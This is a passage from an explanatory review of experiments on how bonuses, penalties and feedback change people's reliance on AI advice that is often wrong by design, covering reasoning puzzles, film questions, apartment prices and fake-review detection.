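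The fact-checkers had to get at least 80% of their ratings right to earn the bonus, and their chance of doing so depended on how many sentences they rated. Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. After six ratings, the minimum for the bonus, the worker has a 42% chance of reaching the target. After 14, about an hour's work, the chance is only 16%. If taking more care raised the worker's accuracy to 75%, the chance after 14 ratings would rise to 28%. That 12-point increase in the chance of a bonus would be worth about seven minutes' pay.

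This worker could reach the target but can't count on it, so they have some reason to take more care. They also have a reason to rate fewer sentences, so the slower pace of workers with a bonus doesn't necessarily mean that they checked more thoroughly. A worker who wrongly believes they are right 95% of the time would see little need for more care, while one who finds most sentences impossible to judge might not try for the bonus. Neither study reports asking workers how likely they thought they were to earn the bonus, so we can't tell from the data whether the targets seemed too easy or too hard.

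## Paying for correct answers when the AI is often wrong

A bonus for each correct answer keeps the stakes the same on every question, unlike a prize or a threshold bonus. Two papers from 2026 report experiments in which people earned this kind of bonus and received AI advice that was often wrong by design. In one, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. In the other, they answered questions about films, and the advice was almost always wrong.

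### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the third experiment, 450 people on Prolific solved seven puzzles. For six of the puzzles, they could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The other puzzle came at a random point and had no chatbot, so it measured how well people did alone.

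The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group received neither the bonus nor the feedback. If the lottery had a single prize, each entry was worth about 2 cents on average, so solving a puzzle correctly was worth about 22 cents.

| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
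|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, if the person opened the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, if the person opened the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers on the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback were much better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted right advice 34.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with a difference of 7.6 points for people without the bonus and feedback, who accepted 87.6% of right advice and 80.0% of wrong advice. General suspicion of the chatbot can't explain this, because suspicious people would also have rejected more of its right answers. When people with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice, they usually found the right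 answer.

The acceptance rates cover only puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, so they could mislead if the bonus changed how often people opened it. Judging from the standard errors, both groups seem to have opened it on roughly 60% of the puzzles, though they may have done so on different ones.

### Better checking or better reasoning

The chatbot's wrong answers were the same mistakes that people tend to make alone, so someone who never looked at the advice could still match it, and would match it less often after thinking harder about the puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, people with the bonus and feedback were wrong 35.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the others. That 21.8-point drop is almost the same as the 22.3-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice.

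Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people solving the puzzles better, without paying more attention to whether the chatbot was right. The comparison is rough because people may have opened the chat on the puzzles they found hardest, and some of the mistakes they made alone were probably not the tempting answer.

The bonus and feedback also did not appear to make wrong advice less harmful to accuracy. Without them, people scored 11.7 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. With them, people scored 18.7 points lower. The difference between these losses is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study used this loss to measure over-reliance, which did not fall by that measure.

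Counting both right and wrong advice, people who got the bonus and feedback scored 63.3% when the chatbot was available, about the same as the 64.2% they scored alone. The other participants scored 49.6% with the chatbot and 42.4% alone. This fits the accept-or-solve model, in which an AI that is right half the time is little help to someone who is right more often than that.

Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They cite the gap in accuracy between puzzles with right and wrong advice as evidence that it persisted despite the bonus and feedback. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, this gap was about 50 points without the bonus and feedback and about 44 points with them.

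A large gap doesn't prove that people accepted advice uncritically. Someone who solves 64% of the puzzles alone and follows the chatbot only on the rest would get all of the puzzles with right advice correct and 64% of those with wrong advice, a gap of 36 points. Both groups did worse with wrong advice than with no chatbot, which is stronger evidence because some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

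### Pay and feedback together

No group in the experiment received only the bonus or only the feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from pay. Learning that a tempting answer was wrong may lead people to look for a trap in the next puzzle, which would also help on the puzzle without AI. Learning that the chatbot's answer was wrong may also lead them to trust it less.

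An experiment that varied feedback but not pay suggests that the second effect can be large. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a chatbot that the researchers set to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

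When people got feedback after each discussion, they followed chatbots with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the chatbots from the start and reduced their reliance only after seeing evidence of mistakes.

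When the chatbot was always wrong, people could learn from feedback to reject every answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right half the time, so learning that it made mistakes would not tell people which answers to reject. People accepted more of its correct advice, which suggests that they also got better at judging individual answers, whether because of the money or because feedback had taught them how the puzzles worked.

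The first puzzle in each session could help separate the effects of pay and feedback, because nobody had received feedback yet. Any difference between the groups on that puzzle would come from the pay, or from people taking extra care because they expected feedback. However, the main results combine all the puzzles. A full test would need four groups: pay only, feedback only, both and neither.

### Film questions with the option to decline

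Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay without feedback in three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, with 812, 843 and 853 people. They used the six film questions mentioned earlier, such as what colour uniform the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They randomly assigned people to have AI advice or not, and to have money at stake or not. In all three experiments, people with money at stake gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. A correct answer was therefore worth 20 cents more than a wrong one, about the same difference as in the puzzle experiment.

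The advice came from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. Two of the 18 stored answers match ones the researchers accepted as correct (a white uniform in one film and a green turtle in another), so a person who copied all of the advice would get about 11% of the questions right on average. People with AI advice and nothing at stake got between 7% and 11% right, no better than if they had copied everything.

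In Study 2, people read the payment rule once at the start and rated their confidence after every question. In Study 3, people saw a reminder of the rule with each question and did not rate their confidence. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study and AI advice | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
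| Study 2, none | 27.6% | 33.4% | 17.3% | 21.1% |
| Study 2, on request | 10.0% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Study 3, none | 27.8% | 26.9% | 31.7% | 40.7% |
| Study 3, on request | 10.5% | 16.0% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Study 4, none | 27.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% |
| Study 4, automatic | 7.2% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |

Declined questions include blank answers, nonsense answers and "I don't know". With AI advice, people rarely declined, and they gave far fewer correct answers than without it. The advice therefore affected more than the questions people would have declined, because it also led them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

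Stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5.5 to 7.3 percentage points among people with AI advice. Among people without it, stakes helped in Study 2 but made no meaningful difference in Studies 3 and 4. One sentence in the Study 4 results reverses the two groups, but the figures and the regression clearly show that the improvement was among people with AI advice.

On memory questions like these, trying harder can't help people recall a detail they never noticed, but it may stop them from replacing a correct memory with the AI's answer. In Studies 3 and 4, paying for correct answers recovered a little over a third of the accuracy that people lost by having AI advice.

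Stakes also reduced requests for advice in Study 2, from 5.44 to 4.93 of the six questions. The drop in Study 3, reported earlier, covers about 12% of the questions. If answering alone raised accuracy on those questions from about 10% to 27%, overall accuracy would rise by about 2 points, less than half of the increase. The rest could come from people who saw the advice and rejected it. Fewer requests would explain more of the increase if people skipped the advice mainly on questions they could already answer.

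### Reminders and automatic advice

In Study 2, stakes did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that these people had forgotten the payment rule, so they added the reminders. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI advice and by 6 points with it, and both increases were statistically significant.

The reminders may have caused this change, but the researchers stopped asking for confidence ratings at the same time, which may have contributed. Among people with no AI and nothing at stake, who saw no reminders in either study, the rate of declining rose from 17.3% to 31.7%. This increase fits the researchers' suspicion that confidence ratings had encouraged people to guess, though the two studies also had different participants.

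The difference between the studies is clearest among people who had AI advice. The effect of stakes on declining grew from 0.4 points to 6.2 points, an increase of about three times its standard error. The effect on requests also grew, from half a request fewer to three-quarters of a request fewer, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

In Study 4, people saw the advice automatically, which changed little. With stakes, they declined 7.1% of the questions, compared with 7.8% in Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice. Accuracy still rose with stakes, by 7.2 points. People in Study 4 couldn't choose to see less advice, so those who did better must have rejected or ignored it. The accuracy gains in the earlier studies therefore may not have depended on people avoiding the AI altogether.

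### When answering is worth the risk

Under the announced payment rule, the average value of answering a question, in cents, is

value of answering = 10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

where p is the chance that the answer is right. Declining is worth zero, so answering pays only when p is above 50%. A person with a 30% chance of being right loses an average of 4 cents by answering. In the puzzle experiment, a wrong answer cost nothing, so even a wild guess was worth submitting.

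We can calculate average earnings per question from Study 3's rates of correct and declined answers if both rates are shares of all six questions. Both almost certainly are. If the researchers had calculated accuracy from answered questions only, anyone who declined all six would have had no accuracy score. Some people probably did decline all six, since one group declined over 40% of questions, yet the accuracy analysis includes everyone without AI and all but one person with AI. The questions that were neither declined nor answered correctly were therefore answered wrongly.

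| Study 3, with stakes | Right | Wrong | Declined | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% | −0.55 cents |
| AI advice on request | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% | −6.0 cents |

Over six questions, a person would lose about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with AI advice. The second loss is close to the whole base payment of £0.30 (roughly 40 US cents). Both groups would have done better on average by declining every question.

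Stakes reduced the losses. Under the same payment rule, people in the groups with no stakes would have lost 1.3 cents per question without AI and 7.7 cents with it. Having money at stake therefore improved the choices of people with AI advice by about 1.7 cents per question, but those choices were still far from the best available.

These figures describe the announced rule, which may differ from what people were paid. Marcoccia and colleagues state that a wrong answer lost 10 cents, but they do not explain how they collected the losses or what happened to people whose total fell below zero. If they never reduced the base payment, some guesses carried no risk. For example, a person who answered one question with a 27% chance of being right, and declined the rest, would gain 2.7 cents on average instead of losing 4.6 cents under the announced rule. People who suspected that the researchers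 would not collect losses had less reason to decline.

### Confidence when money is at stake

A person who feels sure of a wrong answer sees no financial reason to decline to give it, even if wrong answers lose real money. In Study 2, people with AI advice rated their confidence at an average of 75.9 out of 100 with nothing at stake and 73.5 with stakes, which was not a statistically significant difference. If 73.5 meant a 73.5% chance of being right, they would expect to gain 4.7 cents per question, but they actually lost an average of 6.4 cents.

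This helps explain why the payments had limited effects. The penalty gave people a reason to withhold answers they doubted, but people with AI advice doubted few of their answers and got no feedback to correct their confidence. Changing how accurate they believed their answers were would probably do more than raising the reward, as with the worker in the accept-or-solve model who overestimates the AI's accuracy.

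Without AI, average confidence was much lower, and stakes raised it from 29.6 to 37.7. Accuracy also rose in that study, from 27.6% to 33.4%, so people may have been more confident partly because they were right more often. The averages are only a rough guide to how well people judged their chances, because people also rated their confidence on questions they declined and the rating scale did not ask for a probability.

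The direction of that change is a little surprising, because the possibility of losing money can make people less confident. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, people learned which choices gained or lost money. They performed equally well whether they were trying to gain money or avoid losing it, but they were less confident when trying to avoid losses. Marcoccia and colleagues attached both a gain and a loss to every question, so we can't tell from their results how either one alone would affect confidence.

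In the puzzle experiment, the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 82.2% on puzzles with the chatbot available and 77.5% on the puzzle without it. Confidence did not differ detectably between puzzles with right and wrong advice, and neither the bonus nor the feedback reliably changed it. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

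### Telling good advice from bad

The two designs support different conclusions because only Shaw and Nave gave people a substantial amount of correct advice, which let them measure whether people kept it while rejecting wrong advice. In the film experiments, someone who rejected every answer without reading it would look the same as someone who checked every answer and found it wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrates the problem using an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table compares two interfaces from that paper with the puzzle experiment.

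| Condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Puzzles, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |
| First interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Second interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

People accepted wrong advice less often with the first interface, but they were no better at telling it from correct advice. Stakes in the film experiments could have had a similar effect.

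If the AI had been right on 90% of the film questions, the same drop in requests as in Study 3 would have lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. This assumes that people would have got 27% of the extra questions they answered without the AI right.

The puzzles were also easier to check. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, but someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform can't work it out. This difference and the feedback may each explain part of the stronger response in the puzzle experiment, so comparing the two papers can't isolate the effect of either.

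### Looking up answers elsewhere

Neither paper reports tracking whether people checked the advice against outside sources. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, but a bonus gives people a reason to ignore that instruction, and another chatbot could have solved the puzzles. Some of the large improvement on the puzzle without AI could have come from outside help.

People could also look up the answers to the film questions. Several newer AI models often answered most of them correctly, though every model the researchers tried failed on the question about a character's car. If the stakes had led many people to use search engines or other chatbots, accuracy should have risen among people without AI advice. It rose by about 6 points in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4, where participants saw reminders about the money. Widespread searching therefore seems unlikely in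 those two studies, at least among people without AI advice. People with AI advice may have behaved differently, because a suspicious answer gives them something specific to check.

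## When performance pay makes people follow advice more, or less

In the puzzle and film experiments, money helped partly because it led people to reject bad advice. When the advice is better than the person's own judgement, extra effort can lower accuracy by leading them to reject it. Researchers who tested performance pay with good advice have found that the pay can make people follow the advice less or more.

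### Abandoning a good formula

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) reports an experiment in which people predicted student honours with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. They scored 66% without performance pay and 63% when each correct prediction earned 10 cents. Both groups would have done better by always using the formula. If people overrode it at random, each override lowered their score by an average of 0.4 correct answers, so they would have overridden it for about 2 of the 20 students without the bonus and 3.5 with it. One or two extra overrides per person would therefore explain the whole difference.

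People also lost very little money by abandoning the formula. A drop in accuracy of 3 percentage points over 20 predictions means 0.6 fewer correct answers, or 6 cents less in pay.

Overconfidence could explain why a bonus would have this effect. Suppose the formula is right 70% of the time, and someone believes they can predict honours with 80% accuracy. With no bonus, they may as well use the formula and save the effort. At 10 cents per correct prediction, they expect to earn an extra cent each time by working out the answer themselves, so they will do so if avoiding the effort is worth less than a cent to them. If they are really right only 60% of the time, they will earn on average a cent less per prediction than if they had used the formula.

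Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, reported similar "paradoxical effects" among people who had a decision aid. Ashton studied financial incentives, feedback and the need to justify decisions. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early summary of their own research, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues attribute both results to unproductive effort. In their view, people who could earn more seem to have worked on their own answers when they should have relied on the aid.

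### Estimating apartment prices

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a much larger experiment. The 1,489 participants, who were about 25 years old on average, estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. For each apartment, they saw a photo, a description, review scores and a map.

About a third of the participants worked without advice. The others gave a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on real Vienna listings, using features such as the number of beds and the district.

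Participants worked under fixed pay, individual performance pay, which depended on the accuracy of their own estimates, or a tournament.

The algorithm's advice was much more useful than people's own estimates. When Greiner and colleagues used both to predict the true price, the best combination gave the advice about 16 times as much weight as the person's first estimate. People who wanted to be accurate should therefore have moved almost all the way to the advice. Performance pay did not detectably change this weighting, so people paid for accuracy had no more reason to trust their own estimates than people who weren't.

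The table shows how the two performance contracts changed behaviour compared with fixed pay, among people whose advice came with a plain description of the algorithm. Weight on advice is how far people moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance to it. The effects on this measure are averages over the ten apartments.

| Measure | Individual performance pay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first estimate | +6.4 seconds | +5.6 seconds |
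| Time on final estimate | +0.9 seconds | +0.4 seconds |
| Weight on advice | +0.10 | +0.06 |

Both contracts led people to work longer and follow the advice more. Someone whose first estimate was 50 below the advice would move about 5 closer to it under individual performance pay.

Almost all of the extra time went into the first estimate, before people saw the advice. On fixed pay, people who were going to receive advice spent about 6 seconds less on this estimate than people who worked alone. Performance pay removed most of that difference. But the extra time did not make first estimates detectably more accurate when people had the plain description, and people then moved further away from those estimates after seeing the advice.

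The extra time also does not seem to explain why people relied more on the advice. On the first apartment, people with individual performance pay took 24 seconds longer in total than people on fixed pay. Over the last five apartments, the difference averaged less than 4 seconds and was no longer statistically significant. The difference in weight on advice shrank much less, from 0.14 on the first apartment to 0.09 on the last five.

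Questionnaire answers suggest that performance pay changed how much people used the advice more than what they thought of it. Under both performance contracts, people's ratings of how much they had used the algorithm rose by about 8 points, from roughly 47, and they did not report using the listing information any less. They rated the algorithm only slightly more credible, and this difference was not statistically significant at the usual level under either contract.

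These results don't fit the simplest version of the accept-or-solve model, in which people on fixed pay already accept all the advice. In this experiment, people on fixed pay evidently had a reason other than money to stay near their own estimates. They may have enjoyed guessing, or felt attached to an answer they had just given. Paying them for accuracy could then have made them more willing to give up that answer.

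### More reliance with little gain in accuracy

Following good advice more closely should have made people more accurate, but the gain was too small to detect. Among people on fixed pay, the algorithm's advice greatly reduced the average error. The further reduction from adding either performance contract was only about 3% as large. Greiner and colleagues reported in an early summary that incentives improved performance both with and without advice, but the abstract of their 2024 working paper mentions only the increases in time and reliance.

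The benefit of giving advice more weight depends on how far off the first estimate was. Suppose an apartment costs 100, a person's first estimate is 140 and the advice is 105. Moving halfway to the advice gives an estimate of 122.5, and moving 60% of the way gives 119, which reduces the error by 3.5. If the first estimate were 106, the same increase in weight would reduce the error by only 0.1.

Greiner and colleagues suspected that such differences between people had hidden the benefit. They recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice the group's average weight. Under this assumption, the extra reliance under individual performance pay would have significantly reduced the error, though by only about 6% as much as having the advice did. The tournament still had no significant effect.

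Performance pay did more for some people who had no AI advice. On the second to fifth apartments, the tournament reduced errors among people without advice by about a third as much as AI advice reduced them among people on fixed pay. It made almost no difference to people with the plain AI advice, who already had a good estimate and so had much less to gain from trying harder. The effect on people without advice was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the last five rounds, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

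### Why a tournament might discourage copying

A tournament can reward people for ignoring good advice that everyone else has. Suppose ten people compete for a €10 prize by estimating a price. If they all submit the algorithm's estimate, they tie and each can expect €1. If one of them instead submits a different estimate that is closer to the true price 30% of the time, that person can expect €3, despite being less accurate than the algorithm most of the time.

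This attraction should weaken when the contest covers many estimates, because a less accurate person is unlikely to stay lucky. It also depends on people thinking about what their competitors will do. Someone who only wants to be as accurate as possible will follow good advice under either contract.

In the apartment experiment, the tournament raised weight on advice slightly less than individual performance pay did, as one would expect from this kind of competition. However, the difference depends on how researchers handle unusual answers. The table counts anyone who moved past the advice as having moved exactly to it, and anyone who moved away from it as having ignored it. When Greiner and colleagues kept the original values, both contracts raised the weight by about 0.11. So there is no clear sign that people avoided the advice in order to stand out.

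### Describing the algorithm as partly human

Greiner and colleagues also varied how they described the advice. They told some people that it came from an AI algorithm, and others that it also drew on the expertise of five people who knew Vienna's property market. The table shows how much weight people put on the advice under each combination of pay and description, compared with fixed pay and the plain description. The figures combine the effects for different rounds.

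| Pay | AI only | AI and human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | +0.05 |
| Individual performance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Tournament | +0.06 | +0.07 |

Mentioning the experts made people on fixed pay follow the advice more, but it added little or nothing for people whose pay depended on accuracy. Performance pay and the mention of experts may have overcome the same reluctance to follow an algorithm, so either was enough. The evidence that the mention mattered less under performance pay is uneven. When the researchers analysed each round separately, the mention had a significantly smaller effect under individual performance pay than under fixed pay only for the first apartment. Its effect under tournament pay did not differ significantly from its effect under fixed pay in any round.

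It is also unclear why the description worked. People on fixed pay did not rate the advice as significantly more credible when they read about the experts. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked 1,516 people to imagine receiving the combined advice. Some read only the original description, while others also read how the algorithm and the experts had worked together, for example that the experts had adjusted the algorithm's prediction. On average, people rated the credibility of each of the six versions at about 6 out of 10.

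Every description of AI in the survey included human experts, so the survey could not test whether mentioning experts makes advice more believable. The results suggest that the details of the experts' involvement matter little, but many people did not take in those details. Only 56% of those who read an extra explanation later recalled it correctly.

An employer could increase reliance on the advice without paying a bonus by telling workers that experts contributed to it. That would help only if the advice is good, because knowing this does not help a worker spot a particular mistake.

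### Learning when to override

In an experiment on production planning, performance pay seems to have drawn people's attention to an algorithm's flaws. Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong describe the experiment in *Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning*. It had 161 participants, according to the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024).

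HRD's *AI made better with a human touch*, an article on a human resources news site, describes the task, in which participants imagined they were production managers and chose how much to make without knowing the demand. Making too much or too little reduced profit. An algorithm recommended an amount, which some participants could override from the beginning and others only in the second half of the experiment. The researchers also compared a piece rate with a flat wage.

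People who could override the algorithm from the start learned more about the task, and the piece rate worked best when they had this early freedom. Ma told HRD that the incentive made people focus on the algorithm's imperfections and look for a strategy to find the best amount in the long run. If they noticed the imperfections but had to follow the algorithm anyway, this bothered them and distracted them from learning.

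Early freedom to depart from the algorithm's advice could also matter more under a piece rate because it leaves more rounds to earn back the pay lost while experimenting. Suppose the task has 20 rounds, and a worker can learn to improve on the algorithm by trying other amounts for five rounds. Each trial costs 10 pence in lost pay, and each later round then earns an extra 5 pence. A worker who can start immediately loses 50 pence and then gains 75 pence over the remaining 15 rounds. A worker who has to wait until round 11 also loses 50 pence but gains only 25 pence, because only five rounds remain after the trials. Under a flat wage, experimenting doesn't change either worker's pay.

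Researchers can easily mistake this kind of experimentation for poor use of advice. During the first five rounds, the worker overrides the algorithm and earns less. If the experiment ended there, performance pay would appear harmful.

Whether incentives help people learn may also depend on how heavily mistakes are penalized. In five experiments on a repeated decision task, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991, *Learning From Feedback*) found that incentives improved performance when penalties for mistakes were light, but not when they were heavy. For example, a production manager who loses most of a round's pay by trying a different amount may not try enough amounts to learn anything.

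The public accounts of the production experiment omit how often people overrode the algorithm and how much their performance improved. They support the idea that incentives can encourage people to study an algorithm's mistakes, but don't show that a piece rate made people rely on it less.

### Why pay changed reliance in different directions

The quality of the advice determines whether following it more will help, but it does not explain why performance pay makes people follow advice more in some cases and less in others. People would have benefited from following both the honours formula and the apartment algorithm, yet performance pay apparently reduced reliance on the formula and increased reliance on the algorithm.

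People's beliefs about the advice could explain the difference, because higher pay gives them more reason to use whichever answer they think is better. Telling people that advice is good may not be enough to change these beliefs, since Arkes and colleagues warned participants that the formula was hard to beat. Students' grades may also seem easier to interpret than the prices of apartments in Vienna.

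The apartment experiment gives this explanation only limited support. Individual performance pay raised the weight on advice by 0.15 among people who were not overconfident and by 0.08 among people who were. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, and even overconfident people followed the advice more when paid for accuracy. Performance pay also had a stronger effect on people who were more familiar with this kind of task, which is hard to explain if familiarity makes people think they can do without the algorithm.

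High regard for algorithms can also lead people to follow advice that isn't especially good. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy advice for forecasting stock prices. They offered the most for algorithmic advice, and paid more than it was worth to them, although it was no more accurate than advice from other sources. Everyone had a financial reason to forecast well, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of pay, but it does show that people with money at stake can still misjudge advice.

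Whether people can combine the advice with their own answer may also matter. For the honours predictions, a person who disagreed with the formula had to choose between its answer and their own. In the apartment experiment, people could work hard on their own estimate and still move most of the way to the algorithm's, so their effort did not have to replace the advice. An experiment could test this explanation by giving everyone the same advice but letting only some of them combine it with their own answer, under both fixed and performance pay.

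The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the effect in the honours experiment was so small. The apartment experiment is stronger evidence about how performance pay affects reliance, because it had a large sample and measured how far people moved towards the advice. However, it covers only one task, and people had little useful knowledge to add to the algorithm's estimate.

In many jobs, some people know things that an algorithm doesn't, and others only think they do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. The study did not vary pay, but it suggests that if a bonus led all the judges to override more often without improving their judgement,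 most would become less accurate, while the best might become more accurate.

Field evidence that isolates the effect of pay is harder to find. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Krakowski and colleagues with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company. The researchers varied incentives along with work procedures, training and decision-making authority, and tried to match these conditions to how each salesperson thinks. Any improvement could have come from the match or from the other changes, even if the incentives alone had no effect.

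## Penalties, unequal rewards and performance pressure

Two payment schemes can cost an employer the same and still affect workers differently. For example, one might pay for each right answer, while the other promises the full sum at the start and deducts some for each mistake. A scheme can also pay more for avoiding one kind of error than another, or reward people for doing more work whether or not it helps.

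In the accept-or-solve model, a 6 pence reward has the same effect as a 3 pence reward with a 3 pence penalty. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, would make the combination with a penalty more effective. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 607 estimates in which losses weigh about 1.8 to 2.1 times as much as gains. If a loss counts double, the 3 pence penalty feels like 6 pence, and the stakes feel like 9 pence instead of 6.

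Loss framing, in which the researcher describes a bonus as money the participant already has and can lose, is meant to increase motivation without changing the amounts paid. Stronger motivation may not reduce reliance on AI, though, because a worker who fears a loss will favour whichever answer seems safer, and that may be the AI's.

### A bonus that shrinks with each mistake

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used loss framing to put Mechanical Turk workers under pressure. The workers judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. They answered, saw an AI's answer and answered again, without learning whether they were right. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong about half the time.

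One group expected a fixed $5 for the task. The other expected the same $5 plus a bonus that shrank with each mistake. In one block of eight reviews, the bonus started at $2 and each mistake cost 80 cents. In the other block, it started at $1 and each mistake cost 10 cents. In the end, the researchers paid everyone the same $5 bonus.

The penalty for a mistake was eight times as large in one block as in the other, but raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would add less than twice as much to the expected bonus, about 14 cents compared with 8 cents. The gap was this small because three mistakes wiped out the $2 in the high-penalty block, so someone who guessed on all eight reviews had only a 14% chance of keeping any of it.

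Haduong and Smith ran a second experiment in which the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. The table compares workers who could lose a bonus with workers on fixed pay in the same experiment.

| Condition | Switching to right advice | Keeping a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents per mistake | More often (p = 0.008) | No difference (p = 0.995) |
| 10 cents per mistake | No clear difference (p = 0.530) | Less often (p = 0.013) |
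| 80 cents, with explanations | No clear difference (p = 0.553) | Slightly less often, not significant |
| 10 cents, with explanations | No clear difference (p = 0.261) | Less often (p = 0.009) |

Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. The improvement over fixed pay was in accepting good advice. Workers facing the 80-cent penalty were no better at resisting bad advice than workers on fixed pay, and those facing the 10-cent penalty were worse.

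Even the improvement is doubtful. The effect sizes in the first experiment were about 0.02, on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to score higher and 1 means everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. With only 85 workers, a difference that small could not be significant if each worker counted once, so the test probably treated every answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, and ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. When the researchers combined both experiments in a regression with one score per worker, the only clear effect of performance pay was that people kept right answers against wrong advice slightly less often.

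Accuracy was 48% on fixed pay and 49% with the shrinking bonus, no better than guessing. The task may have offered too little information for extra care to improve accuracy. The researchers also rejected about 75% of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the results come from an unusual minority of participants.

Explanations did not add to the effect of pressure. Haduong and Smith suspect the explanations made the AI too persuasive, even though the highlighted words could be as uninformative as "is". The comparison between the two experiments is weak because they used different workers, and explanations had no significant effect in the regression.

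Neither experiment offered the same bonus as a gain, so the results cannot separate the effect of having a bonus from the effect of being able to lose it.

### Longer thought and more wrong advice accepted

Another paper with the main title *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes made over-reliance worse. The analysis covered 52 people on Prolific who diagnosed a made-up disease in images of imaginary creatures. They judged 40 images alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28.

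The low-stakes group could earn £1.50, but would get less if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50, but would get less if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson also told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild. Everyone later received the full £4.50.

The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. When their initial answer was right and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 33% of the time under high stakes and 42% under low stakes. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

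When stakes were low, people who thought longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, with an increase of one standard deviation in time roughly tripling the odds. When stakes were high, the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure.

Accepting all the AI's advice was a poor way to earn the larger bonus, because the AI was right 70% of the time. Johnson set a lower limit of 60% accuracy for the low-stakes group and 75% for the high-stakes group. If each bonus fell steadily to zero at that limit, someone who accepted all the advice would have kept £1 under low stakes and nothing under high stakes. People may not have worked this out, although the AI was also right 70% of the time in the practice trials. The experiment changed the size of the bonus,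 the target and the story at the same time, so any of them could have caused the difference between the groups.

### Choosing an AI or a human under threat of loss

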